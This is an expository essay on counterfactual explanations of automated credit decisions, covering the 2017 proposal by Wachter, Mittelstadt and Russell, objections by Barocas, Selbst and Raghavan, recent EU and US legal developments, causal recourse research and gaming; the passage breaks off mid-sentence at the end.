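# Criticisms of Chris Russell's counterfactual explanations and the limits of recourse

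## What counterfactual explanations are and why Russell and his coauthors proposed them

A counterfactual explanation is a statement of how a person's data would have had to differ to change an automated decision about them. In 2017 Sandra Wachter, a lawyer, Brent Mittelstadt, a philosopher, and Chris Russell, a computer scientist, proposed that organisations explain their automated decisions this way. Russell works on computer vision and responsible AI, and is now part of the Oxford Internet Institute's Research Programme on AI, Government and Policy. Much of the criticism of the proposal concerns recourse, a person's ability to turn an unfavourable decision into a favourable one by their own actions.

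Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, introduce the idea with a refused loan. The lender tells the applicant that it turned her down because she earns £30,000 a year and would have approved the loan if she earned £45,000. She learns that this change, with everything else about her held constant, would have reversed the decision, but not how the lender's model uses income to decide.

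The general form of a counterfactual explanation is that the model returned one score because certain features (the items of data it uses, such as income) had certain values, and would have returned another score if those values had been different. Many such statements are true of any refusal. For Russell and his coauthors, the ideal one changes the data as little as possible, and so describes what philosophers following David Lewis call the closest possible world. They argue that this counts as an explanation because it gives the reason for a belief, whether or not the belief is sound. In one of their examples, a man trusts someone because she is a Capricorn. "If she were not a Capricorn, he would not trust her" explains his trust even if astrology is nonsense. Similarly, the loan statement describes the lender's model, and would be correct even if income had no bearing on whether people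 repay.

The authors set out three things an explanation should help the applicant do. The first is to understand why the decision went as it did. The second is to contest it. If she really earns £50,000, she now knows which record to correct. Without the explanation, she might have to check tens of thousands of items because, on the authors' reading, European data protection law does not require the decision-maker (the organisation that runs the model, here the lender) to identify the records that mattered. The third is to see what she could change to get the result she wants in future, "based on the current decision-making model".

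### Explaining a decision without opening the model

When Wachter and colleagues wrote their paper, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) was about to take effect, and lawyers were arguing over whether it contained a "right to explanation". Most people on either side assumed that explaining a decision meant revealing the model's logic. Wachter and colleagues thought any such right would face obstacles. They found no binding right in the text, and the rules on automated decisions covered only decisions made solely by machines that had legal or similarly serious effects. The logic of a modern model is also very hard to convey. Even the toy network in their own experiments has 941 weights, and the large image-recognition networks of the time had more than ten million. Decision-makers also have reasons not to disclose this logic. They want to protect trade secrets and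 the privacy of the other people in the data, and they fear gaming, where applicants change the features a model uses without changing the quality it is meant to predict.

A counterfactual explanation avoids most of this. The applicant can follow a sentence about her income without understanding the model. The lender reveals only a few dependencies between data and outcome, without disclosing its formula or anyone else's records. Russell and his coauthors expect little leakage of secrets and little gaming, provided that there is a reasonable limit on how many explanations each applicant can demand.

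They also thought their proposal better suited to lay people than the main technical alternative, which fits a simple model to the complicated one in the neighbourhood of a single case. It is hard to decide how big that neighbourhood should be. They compare the problem to helping a driver who asks which way is north. Pointing is enough for a short trip, but on a longer one the road may double back. In an appendix they take a wavy curve with one input and ask how to bring the score down to −10. One straight-line approximation suggests an input of −2.5, where the true score is 91.5. Two others imply that no score except 0 is possible. A counterfactual search returns an input of 2.15, which works. They grant that a counterfactual would not help a person who wanted to know the local slope.

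Russell and his coauthors recommended that decision-makers give these explanations to anyone who asks, for approvals as well as refusals, whether or not a human took part in the decision and even if its effects were minor.

### How the search works

Take the applicant's record x, a list of numbers, and the trained model f, which turns any such record into a score. Keep the model fixed. Pick the score y′ that the applicant would have needed, and look for a new record x′ that earns it while staying as close to x as possible:

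minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = y′

Here d is the distance function, which measures how large a change to the data is. For a loan, y′ is the score at which refusal switches to approval. Records that score exactly y′ form the decision boundary, and the search looks for the nearest one.

Wachter and colleagues fold the condition into the quantity they minimise, as a penalty:

minimise over x′, maximise over λ: λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

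The squared term is zero when x′ hits the target score and grows as it misses, and λ sets how heavily a miss is penalised. A large enough λ makes the total arbitrarily large for any x′ that misses, so in principle only records that hit the target can minimise it. In practice, Russell and his coauthors solve for x′, raise λ, solve again, and stop once the score is close enough. This form is convenient because people train neural networks by minimising a very similar quantity, so the same software can be used for both. The search can end at a record that has a lower total than those near it but not the lowest overall. Russell and his coauthors therefore start from several random points and keep the best result, and they note that the other results can serve as additional explanations.

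None of this specifies d, and a choice of d that looks reasonable can give very bad results. Russell and his coauthors show this with data on American law students, which fairness researchers use because models trained on it are biased against Black students. A small network predicts first-year grades from race, earlier grade-point average (GPA) and score on the law school entrance exam (LSAT). Each counterfactual describes what would have to change for a student's predicted grade to be exactly average, which is 0 on this scale. The figures below come from the March 2018 revision of the published text; the first version, posted in 2017, has different tables.

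Their first attempt squares the change in each feature and adds up the squares. The dataset records race as 0 for white and 1 for Black, but the search treats it as a number that can take any value, and for five students it returned race values of 0.3, 0.9, −0.3, −0.4 and −1.0. The value fell for the three students who needed a higher grade and rose for the two who needed a lower one, which fits the bias in the model. Capping the variable at 0 and 1 would still allow 0.3 and 0.9, so Russell and his coauthors ran the search twice, once with race fixed at each value, and kept the closer answer.

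After that repair, one student needed a GPA of 8.4 and another a GPA of −1.6, on a scale that normally stops at 4. A one-point difference is very large in GPA and small on the exam, but the plain sum of squares counts both equally. The table shows the results for one Black student, whose predicted grade was well below average, under the distance functions that Russell and his coauthors tried.

| Distance function | GPA | LSAT | Race, left free | GPA, race fixed at 0 or 1 | LSAT, race fixed at 0 or 1 | Race, fixed at 0 or 1 |
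|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original record | 2.4 | 28.5 | 1 | 2.4 | 28.5 | 1 |
| Sum of squares | 2.6 | 28.6 | −0.4 | 4.8 | 29.4 | 0 |
| Squares, each divided by the standard deviation | 2.7 | 37.4 | 0.2 | 2.6 | 35.7 | 0 |
| Absolute changes, each divided by the median absolute deviation | 2.4 | 39.3 | 0.2 | 2.4 | 35.8 | 0 |

The last row is the distance function that the authors recommend. It divides the change in each feature k by that feature's median absolute deviation (MAD) and adds the results:

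d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

The MAD measures how much a feature typically varies from person to person. Suppose five applicants earn £20,000, £25,000, £30,000, £40,000 and £50,000. The median is £30,000, the gaps from it are £10,000, £5,000, £0, £10,000 and £20,000, and the median gap is £10,000. A rise of £15,000 is then a change of 1.5 MADs, and we can compare this with a change in a different feature. If the top earner made £100,000 instead, the MAD would stay at £10,000, but the standard deviation, the more usual measure of spread, would jump from about £11,000 to about £29,000. If we used the standard deviation, one rich applicant would therefore make the same pay rise look much smaller for everyone.

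Adding absolute changes instead of squared ones has a different purpose, which is to keep explanations short. With squares, changing one feature by two units adds 4 to the total, while changing two features by one unit each adds only 2, so the search spreads small changes over the whole record. With absolute changes, both add 2. Spreading the change no longer reduces the total, and the search tends to change the few features that move the score most. In the law-school results, GPA did not change for any of the five students. Three of the explanations involve only the exam score, and the other two, both for Black students, combine a higher exam score with being white.

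### What the authors conceded in 2017

Nobody can act on an instruction to be white, but Wachter and colleagues value that result because it shows that the model's treatment of those students depends on race. They warn that an explanation that omits race does not show that race played no part, since the explanations for the white students came from the same biased model and did not change race. To find systematic bias, they recommend large-scale statistics over explanations of single decisions.

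The same weakness applies beyond race. Russell and his coauthors admit that a single counterfactual may point the applicant to data that is correct and that she cannot change, even when another change within her reach would have worked. They propose giving her several diverse explanations, which change different features. The 2017 paper has no systematic way to generate such a set beyond keeping the extra results from repeated searches. Russell published a dedicated method in 2019.

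Russell and his coauthors make a larger concession about cause and effect. Their search uses no causal model, which would describe how changing one feature changes others, so it treats every feature as if it could change alone. They call this assumption naive but defend it on two grounds. First, an explanation can help an applicant check her data for mistakes, and mistakes plausibly do occur one at a time. A clerk who mistypes an income does not also change the recorded length of anyone's employment. Second, they doubt that decision-makers could build an accurate causal model and explain it to lay people. They give the example of a diabetes dataset that includes age, body mass index and number of pregnancies, where it would be extremely hard to work out how each measurement depends on the others.

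The first of these grounds is useful for contesting a decision but much less useful for changing a future one, because a real pay rise, unlike a typing error, usually comes with other changes. Russell and his coauthors acknowledge that if an applicant raises her income by changing career, the side effects may undermine the explanation as a guide to what she should do. They reply that a counterfactual can change several features together, such as income and career, and that even a poor guide to action still shows which data influenced the past decision. But the search can change income and career together only if someone already knows they are linked, and that is the kind of causal knowledge the method was meant to do without.

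They also describe the MAD-weighted distance as only "a sensible first choice" and leave the question of which distances suit which kinds of decision to later work. They say the advice holds only while the model stays much the same, or if the decision-maker freezes it for that applicant or agrees by contract to honour the explanation for a set period.

### How the legal claim has fared

Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles people subject to certain automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Wachter and colleagues read this as a right to a general overview of the system, but not to the reasons for one's own result. The GDPR mentions an explanation only in Recital 71, which is part of the non-binding preamble. On that reading, counterfactual explanations would exceed what the law requires, and decision-makers would be offering them voluntarily.

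The Court of Justice of the European Union has since taken a different view of the law, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. The information the agency later gave her suggested that her credit standing was very good. An expert for a court in Vienna recommended disclosing the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and a list of scores from the surrounding twelve months. The Vienna court then asked the Court of Justice what the agency had to disclose to her.

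In its judgment of 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22, the Court held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation", both of how the mechanism works and of the result it produced for them. This contradicts the 2017 paper's reading of the law. The Court also ruled that a complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. For profiling of this sort, the Vienna court "could" find it sufficient to tell the customer how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result, which is close to the remedy the paper proposed.

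That comes close to endorsing counterfactual explanations, though the Court does not use the term. The wording permits such an explanation but does not require one, specify which data to vary, or ask for the smallest change. The Court also gave decision-makers less protection for trade secrets than they wanted. An agency that claims secrecy must show the material to a regulator or court, which then weighs the interests case by case, and national law may not impose a blanket ban on access.

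Some commentators think the applicant also lost something in the ruling. NYU's *Explaining Credit Scores* objects that experts acting for consumers could have simplified or audited the formula, but only if they were allowed to see it. *Dun & Bradstreet*, whose subtitle calls the ruling a pyrrhic victory, also regrets the exclusion of in-depth technical information. Both complaints concern the applicant's ability to challenge a decision, as did the Court's reasoning. It held that the main purpose of the right is to let people express their point of view and contest the result. The judges did not discuss helping an applicant get a better decision next time.

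## The objections of Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, ask whether counterfactual explanations help applicants get a better decision next time. They object that even a true explanation that mentions two or three features leaves out all the others, and somebody has to decide which ones to leave out. They call any explanation of this kind a feature-highlighting explanation. The term covers both counterfactual explanations and the much older "principal reasons" that American lenders must give when they refuse credit.

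### Near misses and worst deficiencies

The duty to give principal reasons comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a 1974 anti-discrimination law, and from Regulation B, which implements it. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for the regulation, publishes an official interpretation. According to the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant, and the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against her. For example, the lender can cite "length of residence" without adding that it was too short.

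The interpretation suggests that the lender can give as reasons the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average, either of people who only just passed or of all applicants. Neither method uses the decision boundary, so the results can differ sharply from a counterfactual explanation.

Suppose a lender awards points for income, length of employment and payment history, and approves anyone who reaches 100. People who just pass score 30, 30 and 40 on average. An applicant who scores 38, 43 and 10 has 91 points, so the lender refuses her. Her payment history is 30 points below the average, so that is the principal reason for the refusal. But she needs only nine more points, and the smallest change that earns them may be a pay rise. A counterfactual explanation would then name income, even though she already scores above the average there.

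Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan think there is a case for both principal reasons and counterfactual explanations. Principal reasons justify the decision by identifying what the lender held against the applicant, while counterfactual explanations serve as advice. An applicant who gets only the advice may never learn that the model treated another factor as a crucial mark against her.

A large revision of Regulation B this year left the duty to state reasons in place. The CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* summarises a final rule of 22 April 2026 that removed the "effects test", under which a lending practice could be unlawful if it disproportionately harmed a protected group, even if nobody intended to discriminate. None of the changes it lists concerns the notice of reasons. The rule's effective date was 21 July, according to the Government Accountability Office's report to Congress, *Consumer Financial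 Protection Bureau* (2026). *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued over the rollback on 29 October.

The agency also withdrew two circulars on the notices in May 2025, according to the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance*. One was about refusals based on complex algorithms. The other (CFPB, 2023) considered whether lenders using AI may tick reasons on a sample form when those reasons do not fit the case. The official interpretation still rules this out, because the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored".

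From 1 January 2027, banks in Colorado must show customers all the data that an AI system used to refuse them a loan and give them a way to correct mistakes, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026). Banks would not have to choose which features to disclose, but a complete list alone would not tell applicants which ones mattered.

### Putting different features on one scale

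Barocas and colleagues say that feature-highlighting explanations rest on four assumptions:

- A change in a feature corresponds to something a person can do.
- The training data alone can tell us how large a change in one feature is compared with a change in another.
- Advice about one decision can ignore the rest of the applicant's life.
- The model stays the same over time, is monotonic (moving a feature in the recommended direction always helps), and gives only yes-or-no answers.

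Using training data to compare features is a problem even if the model never changes and the applicant can do exactly what the explanation says. An applicant might pass with either $7,000 more income or one more year in her job. If a year is equivalent to $5,000 in one lender's data, the extra income is the larger change, worth 1.4 years, so the lender recommends waiting a year. If a year is equivalent to $10,000 in a second lender's data, the same income is worth only 0.7 years, so that lender recommends a pay rise.

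The distance function that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell recommended, which divides each change by the feature's median absolute deviation (MAD), can produce this disagreement. Suppose the MAD for length of employment is two years at both lenders, but the MAD for income is $10,000 at the first and $20,000 at the second. Then the extra year counts as 0.5 at both lenders, while the extra $7,000 counts as 0.7 at the first and 0.35 at the second. The applicant gets different advice because the second lender's past customers had more varied incomes, which has nothing to do with how hard it would be for her to earn more.

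Both pieces of advice are true. The obvious fix is to measure how much money, time or effort each change would take, but this differs from person to person and the lender does not know it. One applicant can ask for more hours at work tomorrow, while another cannot because they care for a parent.

Explanations that always give the easiest change can also hide discrimination. They will never include race, even when the decision depended on it, and the applicant may believe she was refused because of something within her control. The law-school experiment of 2017 exposed the model's bias only because its distance function ignored whether people can change their race. A distance function based on how hard each feature is to change would have given more practical advice but hidden the bias.

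### Asking applicants what they can change

Work on personalised recourse suggests asking applicants how difficult different changes would be for them, since this is otherwise unknown. In *From Universal to Individualized Actionability*, Budde, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) propose that before the search begins, applicants rule out the features they cannot change and, if they like, rank or score the rest by difficulty. The search then changes only the permitted features and penalises changes to the harder ones more heavily.

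Budde and colleagues tested this on artificial loan data modelled on a German credit dataset. Four of its seven features could be changed: income, savings, loan duration and loan amount. They had no data on real preferences, so they simulated applicants who could change all four features or a random selection of them. They compared a slow, exhaustive search with a fast neural network. The search had complete information about how the features affect each other and could return only plausible records, meaning those at least as likely in the data as the applicant's own. For the neural network, they favoured plausible records but did not require them.

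| Features the applicant can change | Exhaustive search: finds a change that reverses the refusal | Neural network: finds such a change | Neural network: resulting record is plausible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 95.9% | 99.9% | 88.6% |
| 3 | 79.6% | 99.5% | 68.9% |
| 2 | 53.9% | 99.1% | 48.1% |
| 1 | 22.0% | 83.6% | 25.8% |

The neural network seems to perform better, but mostly because it recommends profiles that are rare in the data. Ranking features caused fewer problems than excluding them. When applicants ranked all four features and ruled out none, the exhaustive search succeeded as often as before, but it still recommended that between 39% and 49% of them change a feature they had ranked as hardest, compared with 61% when the search didn't use the rankings.

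Budde and colleagues also built a stylised case in which race had no effect on anyone's data or on the model, but did affect which two features a person could change. The advice differed between racial groups in how much effort it required and how plausible it was. A lender that assumed everyone could change the same features would not have seen these differences.

So asking applicants can reveal how burdensome changes would be for them, if they answer truthfully. It also shows that there may be no good advice for people with few options. The restrictions were simulated, so it is unknown how many real applicants are in that position. Asking also does not address concealed discrimination, because a method that searches only for changes the applicant can make leaves out race by design.

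### Other parts of life, and other kinds of model

Some advice would help an applicant get a loan but harm him in other ways. Barocas and colleagues imagine a man who is considering a job with better health insurance when he is refused a loan and advised to lengthen his employment. If he stays in his current job to qualify for the loan, he gives up the better insurance. Other changes could have benefits beyond the loan. A pay rise may take more effort than any other suggested change, but it would improve much more than his access to credit.

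The lender cannot see any of this in its data, but the applicant knows it and is free to ignore the advice. I expect most people to consider health insurance for themselves, so the objection is strongest when the applicant is given a single option and believes it is the only one.

A counterfactual explanation also does not show an applicant what would happen if he changed a feature by more or less than the amount it names. If the model is not monotonic, a record close to the recommended one may be rejected. Barocas and colleagues give the example of a model that favours people who have spent two to four years in their job but not those who have stayed five or more. An applicant who waited too long would overshoot this range. Principal reasons have the same problem, since a notice that lists only "length of employment" does not show whether the period was too short or too long. Lenders can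 remove the problem by building models that are monotonic in the features their explanations mention, but counterfactual explanations were supposed to make such constraints on the model unnecessary.

Interest rates are harder to deal with. A lender decides what to charge as well as whether to lend, so "approval" can mean a loan at many different rates. A borrower might want a loan only at a low rate. She is told that she would qualify if she earned more, with no change to her debts, but that loan carries a high rate. To get the low rate, she might have needed to pay off debt instead. She isn't told this, and may conclude that the high rate is the only one available to her. In the 2017 formula, deciding what counts as approval means choosing the target score y′, which someone has to do before the search can start.

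### The autonomy paradox and the power to choose

Counterfactual explanations are meant to increase the applicant's control over her life. Barocas and colleagues argue that to give her useful advice, the lender must judge what is good for her, and to judge well it needs to know about her health, her family and her plans. It could collect such information from social media, for instance, but people might then start choosing their friends with their credit in mind. Privacy is also part of autonomy, so collecting the information would take away some of the control that the explanation was meant to give her. Barocas and colleagues call this the autonomy paradox.

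They admit that giving up information can sometimes leave a person better off. We do not usually think clients lose their autonomy when they tell their lawyers very private things and let them make important decisions. But a lawyer, unlike a lender, has a legal duty to act in the client's interests.

The paradox is weaker if the lender asks the applicant for information instead of spying on her. Under the scheme that Budde and colleagues propose, she can rule out a change of job without saying that she is pregnant or ill. This tells the lender something about her, but far less than her social media accounts would. She still cannot control how the lender uses her answers.

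That leaves the lender's power to choose, which to my mind is the more serious objection.

Barocas and colleagues return to the interest rate, which a lender could choose in three ways before explaining how to qualify for it. The lender could let the applicant name the rate she wants. It could pick the rate it thinks right for her, which is paternalistic. Or it could pick the rate that earns it the most money. All three explanations would be true, and she could not tell from the wording which policy the lender had followed.

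Barocas and colleagues argue that little would stop lenders from doing this, though they offer no evidence that lenders do. Regulation B requires no single method for selecting reasons, and the European ruling of 2025 does not specify which data a decision-maker should vary. Giving the applicant several explanations would reduce the lender's discretion but risk revealing the model.

### Three remedies, and what user studies have found

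Barocas and colleagues suggest three ways forward. At a minimum, they want decision-makers to disclose their method of generating explanations, and the law on credit notices to require this. The case for disclosure has grown stronger as the number of methods has increased. In *Recourse Bench*, Ahmed, Khotanlou and colleagues (2026) compare 27 methods and note that their aims sometimes conflict. One method may aim for the smallest change, and another for a change that will still work after the model is updated. Disclosure would let a regulator or a consumer group check whether a lender's method favours the lender. It would do less for an individual applicant, who would know how the lender chose her explanation but not what the alternatives were.

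They also think it is worth exploring fiduciary duties, which are legal duties, like a lawyer's, to act in another person's best interests. A lender under such a duty could not steer an applicant towards the most profitable rate. Of the remedies, this one addresses the power to choose most directly, and lenders would probably resist it most, since their profits depend on the terms they offer.

Finally, they call for research into what people do when they receive these explanations. They suggest following refused applicants over time to find out which paths led to approval, and talking to people about how they deal with credit decisions.

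Since then, user studies have mostly measured which explanations people prefer and whether they feel able to act on them. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) reports that a distance function with weights fitted to each person closely matches the explanations that people prefer. That supports the claim that the burden of making a change differs from person to person, and suggests that a lender could learn these differences. *An Actionability Assessment Tool for Explainable AI* (2024) presents a questionnaire on whether people feel able to act on an explanation, but states that it did not study whether they actually can. Neither study provides the evidence that Barocas and colleagues asked for, because a person may prefer an explanation and feel able to follow it without ever getting the loan.

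### Should understanding come before recourse?

In *Explanation Hacking*, the philosophers Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024) go further than Barocas and colleagues, arguing that explanations meant to help people understand the decision are ethically preferable to those meant to offer recourse.

In their main example, a bank refuses a loan to a 65-year-old woman. She would have got the loan if she had been five to ten years younger, or if she had owed $50,000 less and earned $20,000 more. They stipulate that age weighed most in the decision and that the change in age was the nearest to the decision boundary. Only the second counterfactual gives her advice she can use, but it conceals the main reason for the refusal.

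Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan also think recourse advice shifts responsibility onto the applicant. If a fire spread through a block of flats because the landlord had used illegal, flammable materials, a recourse explanation would be that the fire would not have spread if the tenants had kept no books or furniture along the walls and had installed several fountains. This may be true, but it is absurd as an explanation, and it protects the landlord.

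Their last objection concerns what they call explanation hacking. A complicated model may allow thousands of counterfactuals for one decision, so a company can search until it finds one that suits it. They compare this to p-hacking, in which scientists try different analyses until one yields a publishable result. They recommend that developers register their methods and assumptions in advance and stick to them, even when an applicant dislikes the resulting explanation.

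Sullivan and Kasirzadeh would keep recourse, but they want decision-makers always to give an explanation that aims at understanding, and to label any further advice a recommendation. The examples support this well. The 65-year-old needs to know that her age played a part in the decision to challenge the bank, and advice about debt cannot replace that. American law already requires part of this. Regulation B does not let a lender leave out a principal reason, so if age was one, the lender would have to state it in the notice, if only in a single word.

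The argument for ranking understanding above recourse is weaker. The fire example works because we know the landlord broke the law. If a bank refuses someone a loan because her debts really are too high for her to repay it, telling her to reduce them does not shift blame from anyone. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh reply that we often do not know whether a model is fair, and so should not assume that it is. That is a reason to give her the main grounds for the decision along with the advice, but it does not show that the grounds are worth more to her.

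The charge of explanation hacking also applies to their own proposal. To identify the "core" reason, a decision-maker needs a way to compare the influence of age with that of debt, which raises the same problem of scales as before. In the example, they stipulate the answer. They admit that they have no general method for finding core reasons and that counterfactuals may be the wrong tool for it. Until there is an agreed method, a bank could choose the measure of influence that makes it look best. Registering the method in advance would help, but it would help recourse explanations just as much.

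Whatever the ranking, understanding has the advantage of being available to people who have no recourse. When Budde and colleagues let their simulated applicants change only one feature, the exhaustive search found nothing to recommend to 78% of them, but a lender could still tell those applicants why it had turned them down.

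## Whether following the advice changes the decision

An applicant who has options needs to know whether using them will get her the loan. A counterfactual explanation describes a record that the lender's model would approve today. It doesn't show how she could change her record to match, or whether the lender will still approve that record when she reapplies.

### From features to actions

Sometimes it is obvious how to follow the advice. A borrower with too many lines of credit can cancel a card or pay off a loan. Barocas and colleagues contrast this with advice to increase one's income, which could mean asking for a raise, working more hours or finding another job. These take different amounts of time. Suppose an applicant would qualify with either $5,000 more income or six more months in his job. If a raise would take six months of gruelling work, he may as well wait the six months instead.

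Other features change only with time, or not at all. Both kinds appear in the results of *Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations* (Russell, 2019), which tested a new search method on home-equity credit data from the scoring company FICO. The method guarantees that explanations are coherent, meaning that each one corresponds to a record that could exist in the original data format. One person in the data had missed a payment a month earlier. According to the first explanation on her list, she would have got a good score if she had no missed payments on record and her last credit inquiry had been 24 months ago. "No missed payments" is a valid entry in FICO's format, but she can no longer make that payment on time. A later explanation required her average time on file to be 298 months instead of 78, a difference of more than eighteen years.

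Russell printed such lists in full for completeness, but says lenders should shorten them before giving them to anyone. Shortening them would remove the eighteen-year wait but not the missed payment, which comes first in the list.

Russell counts waiting as a way to get approved, and for some people it is the easiest. But time changes many features at once. While an applicant waits for a missed payment to get older, her accounts and her last credit inquiry get older too. An explanation that changes only one of these features will often overstate how long she has to wait.

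### A higher income and a lower score

Dependence between features can also hurt the applicant. The numbers in this example are invented, but the pattern comes from a figure by Barocas and colleagues. A lender adds an applicant's income in thousands of dollars to ten times her years in her current job, and approves anyone who scores at least 75. An applicant who earns $50,000 and has been in her job for two years scores 70. The lender rejects her and explains that it would have approved her with an income of $55,000.

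| What she does | Income | Years in job | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies now | $50,000 | 2 | 70 | Refusal |
| Raises her income with nothing else changed | $55,000 | 2 | 75 | Approval |
| Takes a new job | $60,000 | 0 | 60 | Refusal |
| Waits three months and gets a small raise | $53,000 | 2.25 | 75.5 | Approval |
| Waits six months | $50,000 | 2.5 | 75 | Approval |

The new job puts her $5,000 past the target but further from a loan than before. She would have to stay there eighteen months to reach 75. If she had ignored the advice and kept her old job, she would have qualified in six months without any raise. With the small raise, she falls $2,000 short of the target but still qualifies, because the extra three months in the job add 2.5 points.

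The lender's statement was true, since it described a change in income with everything else held constant. But the applicant may not have known that length of employment counted. Barocas and colleagues point out that an explanation lists what the applicant should change but not what she must keep the same.

Wachter and colleagues had a narrower use in mind when they wrote about future decisions. Their example is an applicant deciding whether to reapply after an immediate pay rise. The advice works in this case because nothing else has had time to change.

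The lender could have prevented the failure with the new job by adding "provided you stay in your current job". It could do this without a causal model, because it only needs to know that shorter employment lowers the score. Listing such conditions would be easy with three or four features, but with fifty the list would be too long to be useful and would reveal much of the model.

### Searching for actions

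Amir-Hossein Karimi, Bernhard Schölkopf and Isabel Valera proposed a more general solution in 2021, known as causal recourse. It searches for the cheapest action whose consequences the model would approve, instead of the nearest record. In the notation of Li, Sinnott and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity*, who build on this work, the basic problem is:

minimise over a: cost(a) subject to h(x(a)) ≥ 0.5

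Here a is an action that sets one or more features to new values, and x(a) is the applicant's whole record after the action, including any resulting changes to other features. The model h returns a score between 0 and 1, and the lender approves anyone who scores at least 0.5.

To test an action, the method first sets the chosen features to their new values. It then works through the causal model from causes to effects, recalculating every feature that depends on a changed one. Finally, it runs the lender's model on the resulting record. It recommends the action that leads to approval with the least effort from the applicant.

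The 2017 formula measures the distance between two complete records, so every difference between them counts as part of the change. In causal recourse, only the features that the applicant sets herself count. If a higher income also increases her savings, the extra savings help her application without adding to the measured change, and a smaller raise may be enough. If an action makes another feature worse, the final check includes that effect.

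This still does not fully solve the problem of the new job. A causal model built only from the lender's features can represent "set income to $60,000", but not whether she gets a raise or changes employer, which have opposite effects on her years in the job. Someone has to add the job change to the model separately. Causal recourse therefore still depends on knowing how people actually raise their incomes, the knowledge that Barocas and colleagues said was missing.

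### When several causal models fit the data

Wachter and colleagues doubted from the start that lenders could build accurate causal models, and thought explanations could be useful without them. Li and colleagues provide some evidence for the first claim.

In one example, a mortgage lender knows that savings and debt are related, but not which affects the other. People with savings may use them to pay off debt, or debt may prevent people from saving. The data fit both possibilities equally well. If an applicant takes the easiest action for one possibility and the other is true, the lender refuses the mortgage. Changing both savings and debt works either way, but takes more effort.

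Li and colleagues generalise this. They take every causal model that fits the statistical pattern in the data and search for one action that works in all of them. Such an action may not exist, so they also try requiring it to work in only a certain share of the models. They tested both versions on simulated applicants, because researchers can check the advice against the true causes only in a simulation. In each setting, they fitted the candidate models to 128 records and looked for advice for 1,000 people with unfavourable decisions.

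| Features in the simulation | Strict version: people who get advice | Strict version: advice that works | Looser version (80% of models): people who get advice | Looser version: advice that works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 90.6% | 98.9% | 92.5% | 95.4% |
| 10 | 54.8% | 93.0% | 68.8% | 51.6% |
| 20 | 34.1% | 76.8% | 43.6% | 43.4% |

With 20 features, the looser version gave advice to 436 people instead of 341, but the number for whom it worked fell from 251 to 184. All 436 recommendations passed a fresh check against the fitted models, which is the only kind of check a real lender could make. The looser version lets an action fail in four of the 20 candidate models, and the true model can be one of those four.

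In a loan simulation, the results depended heavily on what applicants could change. The strict version found advice for 93.7% of applicants when they could change their savings directly, and 98.7% of that advice worked, but it found advice for 20% when they could not. When Li and colleagues increased the number of candidate models from four to eight, only 19 of 1,000 applicants got any advice. The looser version helped in this case. It required an action to work in only half of the eight models, so 202 applicants got advice, and more of them succeeded.

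These tests favored causal recourse because the true model was always among the candidates and there were no hidden causes. A real lender could not count on either condition. So Wachter and colleagues were right that causal knowledge is hard to get, but that does not mean lenders can safely do without it. Treating features as independent is itself a causal assumption, and the applicant who took the new job shows what happens when it is false. Li and colleagues suggest that it would be more honest for an unsure lender to report the share of candidate models in which an action works and identify the ones in which it fails.

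### Gaming and real improvement

Barocas and colleagues treat gaming as a special case of the gap between features and actions. When a lender advises an applicant to change a feature, it has a particular way of doing so in mind, such as paying her bills on time for a year. She can often reach the same value in other ways, some of which don't improve her ability to repay.

Russell acknowledged at the end of his 2019 experiments that some people might distort their records, since his explanations show them directly how to get a better credit rating. He wrote that perhaps the most pragmatic response is to build more accurate systems, so that people who improve their scores also become less likely to default.

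Russell needs a model that stays accurate after people respond to it, but a model can predict past repayment very well from features that do not cause it. Suppose people with several credit cards have tended to repay because banks gave extra cards only to reliable customers. The number of cards is then a good predictor until lenders start advising people to open more. Barocas and colleagues say the only way to prevent gaming is to use features that help cause the outcome, which is a much stricter requirement than accuracy on past data.

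It would also rule out some ordinary features. The applicant who waited three months gained 2.5 points only because time passed. She did nothing dishonest, but on Russell's view the points are justified only if three more months in the job make her less likely to default.

*The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) examines how a model's accuracy changes when people follow its advice. In the paper's simulations, a lender scores people with a weighted sum of their features and recommends the action that raises the score most after subtracting the action's cost. A causal model determines how much the action changes the person's features and how much it changes the quality the lender wants to predict. Gaming, such as opening dummy credit card accounts, raises the score without improving that quality.

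The experiments compared an ordinary model, trained once on the original data, with a "stable" model, which stays the same when retrained on the data that result from its own advice. One dataset was simulated loan data with seven features, and the other was records of 30,000 credit card clients in Taiwan, condensed into six features. On both, the ordinary model's error grew relative to the stable model's as people responded more strongly to the advice.

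That counts against the simplest reading of Russell's reply, because the ordinary model fitted the original data best, but it is consistent with a more careful reading in which the lender anticipates how people will respond. Retraining the model after people had responded was not always enough. When Avasarala and colleagues fully retrained it in each round on the simulated loan data, it settled if responses were weak but never settled at the three strongest settings they list. On the Taiwanese data, it settled within a few rounds at every setting.

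The experiment is some distance from a test of real gaming. Avasarala and colleagues simulated all the responses and assumed that the lender knew the causal model. Even in the Taiwanese data, the quality to predict was another model's estimate of default risk, not actual repayment. They measured total prediction error, which rises when scores improve by more than real quality does but does not isolate the part due to gaming. Their advice is also very crude. The recommended action works out as

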